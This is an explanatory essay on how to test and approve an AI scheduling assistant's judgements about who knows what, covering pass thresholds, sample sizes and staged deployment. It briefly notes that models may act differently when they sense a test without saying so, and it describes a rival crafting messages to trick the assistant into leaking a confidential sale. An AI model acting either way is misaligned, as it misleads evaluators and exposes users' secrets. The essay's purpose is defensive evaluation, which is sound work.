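As of December 2026, none of the main official guides to testing AI sets a pass mark for theory of mind. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers how to run automated tests of models, but not how to interpret the results or test agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of similar voluntary practices in January 2026. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* proposed a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around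 their own goals.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published the nearest thing to an official scale. Its *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI on five levels in each of nine areas, including social interaction. To reach a level, a system must "consistently and reliably" have most of the abilities described there, but the OECD sets no numerical threshold. Its experts put GPT-4o at level 2 for social interaction, and the OECD stated that AI "lacks theory of mind". The ratings describe the systems of November 2024, so they can't be used to judge current ones.

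The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a pass mark. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's current text, requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's purpose. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. High-risk uses include some in education, law enforcement and public services, so an assistant that only handles meetings probably isn't covered.

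Even for high-risk systems, the developer has to choose the accuracy threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, point out that the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't define it, and neither does any adopted standard or court decision. They argue that any threshold involves a value judgement about which errors are acceptable. Their example is an app that detects melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well while missing every patient who has it.

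A single threshold for all uses would be wrong, and other industries don't have one. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that US aviation aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which would be an unreasonable target for managing a calendar. They also argue that requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

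### A threshold from costs

Tom can calculate his own mark from three quantities. Let b be the value of a correct action, c the cost of a wrong one, and a the cost of asking first. If the assistant is right with probability p, then on average:

value of acting at once = p × b − (1 − p) × c

value of asking first = b − a

The second line assumes that the answer always leads to the correct action. Acting at once is better when

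p > 1 − a / (b + c)

A mistake leaves Tom b + c worse off than the correct action would. Asking therefore saves him (1 − p) × (b + c) on average, and is worthwhile if this exceeds a. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes the general form of this rule, in which an agent asks only when the expected gain from the answer outweighs the burden of asking. People may do something similar. According to *Act or Clarify?* (2026), they ask when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could achieve with full information.

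Suppose the assistant thinks Ruth knows about the new time. It can stay silent or ask her to confirm that she'll be there at ten. In invented units, correctly staying silent is worth 1, a missed meeting is worth −20, and asking is worth 0.5 less than correctly staying silent. The assistant should then stay silent only if the probability that it is right is above 1 − 0.5/21, or about 97.6%, so an assistant that is right 96% of the time should ask. If a plain message would work as well as the question and is worth only 0.1 less than correct silence, the threshold rises to 99.5%. The assistant needs to be more certain to stay silent when the safe alternative is less trouble, so announcing every change can be the best policy in a small office.

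Suppose Tom's company is secretly preparing to sell itself. A colleague asks the assistant about Friday's documents, and it thinks she is one of the few people who know about the sale. If the harm from a leak is 1,000 and the other values stay the same, the assistant should answer without checking only if it is right more than 99.95% of the time. If nobody is available to ask, the alternative is to say nothing, which is worth zero, so the assistant should answer only if the probability that it is right is above c/(b + c), or about 99.9%.

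Asking doesn't always work, either. If the assistant asks Tom whether Ruth knows the new time, he'll say yes, because he thinks the automatic update reached her. If asking leads to the correct action with probability q, the threshold becomes q − a/(b + c). With q at 99%, the threshold for staying silent falls from 97.6% to 96.6%, only because asking is a worse alternative than before.

The downsides of asking also change from hour to hour. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that compete for one person's attention, where an agent can do other work while it waits for an answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) adds that the value of a question should depend on its timing. Ruth can still change her plans if the assistant asks on Wednesday night, but not if it asks at five to ten on Thursday. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed threshold isn't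 guaranteed to be best when other features of the action vary. Tom should therefore set a threshold for each kind of decision and revise it when the downsides change.

There is some evidence that weighing consequences in this way works. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates how much each possible question would improve its result. In household planning tasks, it satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than an agent fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Those questions were about what a user wanted. The experiments did not test using the same method to decide whether to rely on an agent's judgement of who knows what, so that use remains a reasoned proposal.

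### From a threshold to a sample size

A score of 98% on 50 cases doesn't show that the assistant's true accuracy is above 97.6%, because it may have been lucky. If its true error rate is e, the chance that it gets n independent cases all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. Once this chance falls below 5%, a perfect run is good evidence that the error rate is lower than e. For a threshold of 97.6%, the tester has to show that the error rate is below about 2.4%, which takes 125 cases without a failure. The table also shows how many cases the tester needs if the assistant makes one or two mistakes.

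| Error rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (staying silent about the meeting) | 125 | 198 | 263 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.05% (answering about the sale) | About 6,000 | About 9,500 | About 12,600 |

The tester has to choose the number of cases in advance. Someone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually pass some assistants that should fail.

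Good assistants also often fail a short test. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% easily meets Tom's threshold, but it has only a 28% chance of getting all 125 cases right. With 263 cases and up to two failures allowed, its chance of passing rises to 51%. The International Network recommends calculating such chances beforehand (a power analysis) to decide how many items a test needs.

The cases must also be ones where the assistant made the decision in question. Suppose it handles 1,000 calendar changes, sends a message after 900, and stays silent after 100. If all the messages were needed but ten of the silences were wrong, it scores 99% overall but only 90% for staying silent. The 90% is the score to compare with the threshold. The share of colleagues who have missed the update should also be about the same in the test as in the office, because if hardly anyone in the test has missed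 it, silence will nearly always look right.

It is safer for Tom to decide which kinds of case the assistant should ask about than to rely on the assistant's stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks and asked them after each task how confident they were. Stated confidence matched the average success rate better in recent models than in older ones, but on one of the two sets, the models had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures.

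### Why near-copies don't count

A tester could produce 125 cases in a minute by changing the names and times in one story. An assistant will probably get them all right if it understands the story and all wrong if it misreads it, so the tester learns only how the assistant handles that one story.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates two things that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Tom needs the second, which is more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of those questions. Repeating a question helps to measure how the model does on that question, but can't show how it would do on questions outside the test.

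A standard formula estimates how many independent cases a set of near-copies is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of cases, m is the number of versions of each story, and r is the correlation between results on versions of the same story. Ackerman's asking game has 26 scenarios, and each model played each of them ten times. If a model got all 260 right and we treated them as independent, we could conclude that its error rate was below about 1.1%. With a correlation of 0.5, the 260 cases are equivalent to only 47 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 6%. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to 26, and the limit is about 11%. Without any failures, the tester cannot measure the correlation, so the cautious choice is to count stories rather than cases.

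Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency. If an assistant succeeds in 90% of runs and its runs are independent, it has a 72.9% chance of succeeding in all of three runs (Pass^3) and a 99.9% chance of succeeding in at least one (Pass@3). A supplier could advertise the 99.9%, but Ruth gets one run per meeting, so she should look at the 90%, or at Pass^3 if she has three meetings that week.

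The pattern of failures across runs affects what Tom can do about them. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by Rabanser's team, contrasts an agent that always fails the same tasks with one that fails different tasks each time. If the assistant is always wrong about people who are travelling, Tom can tell it to ask whenever someone is travelling, but he can't give it a rule like that if its errors change from run to run.

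### An opponent who adapts

All these calculations assume that future cases will resemble the test cases, but a rival can search for an unusual message that works. If 1% of plausible messages would fool the assistant, trying 299 of them on a copy gives him a 95% chance of finding at least one. He can then send that message to Ruth's assistant, whose 99% success rate on ordinary messages doesn't protect her against it.

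Published guidance offers little help here. The International Network leaves adversarial probing out of its guide, Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks, and Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks don't include fully adversarial settings. What follows is therefore a proposal:

- **Fix the search effort in advance.** The tester might allow two people and a search program 2,000 attempts over three days, with access to the same model and prompt. A result such as "no damaging failure in 2,000 attempts" describes this search and isn't an error rate. A more determined rival may still succeed.
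- **Report the worst case found.** Tom needs to know whether the worst failure was a needless message or a leak about the sale. The International Network recommends worst-case statistics for assessing risk, and Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their average score so that rare disasters don't disappear in it.
- **Limit what the agent may do.** If the assistant has no access to documents about the sale, no message can trick it into revealing their contents. Limits also lower the threshold. If they reduce the worst loss from 1,000 to 20, the required success rate falls from 99.95% to 97.6%.
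- **Fall back to asking.** The question should go through a channel that the rival doesn't control. A rule could require it whenever a message would change who attends a meeting or who may see a document, so that the assistant doesn't first have to notice that it is under attack.

The last measure could fail if a rival triggers so many questions that Tom starts approving them without reading them. Capping the number of requests from any one sender and automatically refusing the rest would help.

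### Limits of human baselines

Comparisons with people are good for checking the test, which is how Ackerman used his ten players. But ten people are hardly enough to support a requirement that the assistant do as well as a person, because the International Network advises that human baselines should be statistically robust.

Even a large, careful human baseline wouldn't show how much error Tom can accept. If people are right about Ruth 95% of the time and the threshold is 97.6%, a human assistant should ask too. The baseline does help Tom choose between a human assistant and an agent, because an agent that is right 96% of the time would be more accurate than a person who is right 95% of the time, even though both should ask.

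Equal average scores can also come from different mistakes. When NIST analysed the results of 22 language models on a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions. The writers may have misjudged the difficulty, or people and models may struggle with different things. If people and models struggle with different things in social reasoning, the assistant may be right about subtle cases and wrong about some that no colleague would think to check. Tom, who learned to supervise by working with people, would then check the wrong cases.

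### From question tests to supervised use

The following procedure starts with the tests that need the fewest resources, so that a poor assistant fails before it can do any harm. Before starting, Tom writes down the costs, the threshold and the number of cases. The AI Act requires thresholds in advance only for high-risk systems, but the practice is sensible for any system because it is tempting to lower the threshold after seeing the score.

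| Stage | Reason to stop | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask questions about new stories, including some with well-informed characters | It often misjudges beliefs, or treats informed people as mistaken | Published: these controls have exposed both faults |
| 2. Have the complete agent act in the same situations, with repeated runs and reworded instructions | It answers correctly but acts wrongly, or its actions change with the wording | Published: studies have found both problems |
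| 3. Test the components | The action doesn't depend on what the other person believes | Published methods; using them as a condition for approval is a proposal |
| 4. Run enough independent cases to compare the error rate with the threshold | The upper confidence limit is above the permitted error rate | Standard statistics; the cost threshold is a proposal |
| 5. Search for failures with a fixed effort, if anyone has a motive to deceive the agent | The search finds serious harm that limits on the agent can't prevent | Proposal |
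| 6. Let the agent record what it would do with real messages, while people do the work | It does clearly worse than in stage 4 | Proposal |
| 7. Let it act with Tom's approval, then alone on actions that are easy to undo | Tom has to correct it more often than the permitted error rate allows | Published recommendation to match reliability to autonomy; the order of steps is a proposal |

Tom can stop and still use the assistant. If it fails at stage 4, he can have it ask in every such case, or use it only where mistakes do little harm. If it fails at stage 3 because it announces every change regardless of what people know, he may decide that this is all he wants, but then he shouldn't rely on it to judge who may hear about the sale.

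Stage 6 exists because an invented case can differ from the office in ways nobody notices. A model may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, as the International Network warns, and may not mention that it is doing so. Real messages contain fewer such clues. A March 2026 NIST report on monitoring AI systems after release also described a growing need to watch them in real settings as well as test them beforehand.

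In stage 7, as in the trial log, Tom has to see the assistant's decisions to stay silent as well as its drafts.

Real cases accumulate slowly. If the assistant decides to stay silent five times a week, it will take 25 weeks to collect 125 cases. At the same rate, the 6,000 cases needed for questions about the sale would take 23 years. Most of the evidence for stage 4 therefore has to come from invented cases, with real ones used mainly to check whether the invented ones were realistic. For decisions like those about the sale, Tom won't get enough realistic evidence soon enough to be useful, so the assistant should always check with him.

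### When to test again

A result applies to the agent that took the test, in the conditions of the test. Any of these changes should send at least part of the agent's work back for testing:

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model, version or hosting company | The new model may reason differently, and hosts can run the same model with different capabilities | Stages 1 to 6 |
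| New prompt or reasoning setting | Rabanser and colleagues found that many models are sensitive to the wording of instructions | Stages 2 to 5 |
| New memory system, or months of new entries | One false record about Ruth can affect many later decisions | Long cases that use the stored records |
| New colleague, or a colleague's new AI agent | The assistant may depend on the way its present colleagues write | Stage 6 with the newcomer |
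| New task, such as handling contracts | Both the costs and the relevant knowledge are different | Everything, with a new threshold |

The evidence for the first two rows is the strongest. The other rows and the choice of which stages to repeat are reasoned proposals. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend retesting over time even when nobody has changed the agent, because the tools and data around it change.

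The tester should keep the old cases to check that the newer model hasn't lost an ability, as Juneja and colleagues suggest doing with solved tasks. But the retest also needs new cases, because the developer may have used the old ones to adjust the prompt. The International Network calls failing to separate the items used for tuning from those used in the final test one of the most common and consequential mistakes of this kind. Only the new cases should therefore count towards the 125. Until the results are in, the assistant can go back to drafting messages for Tom to approve.
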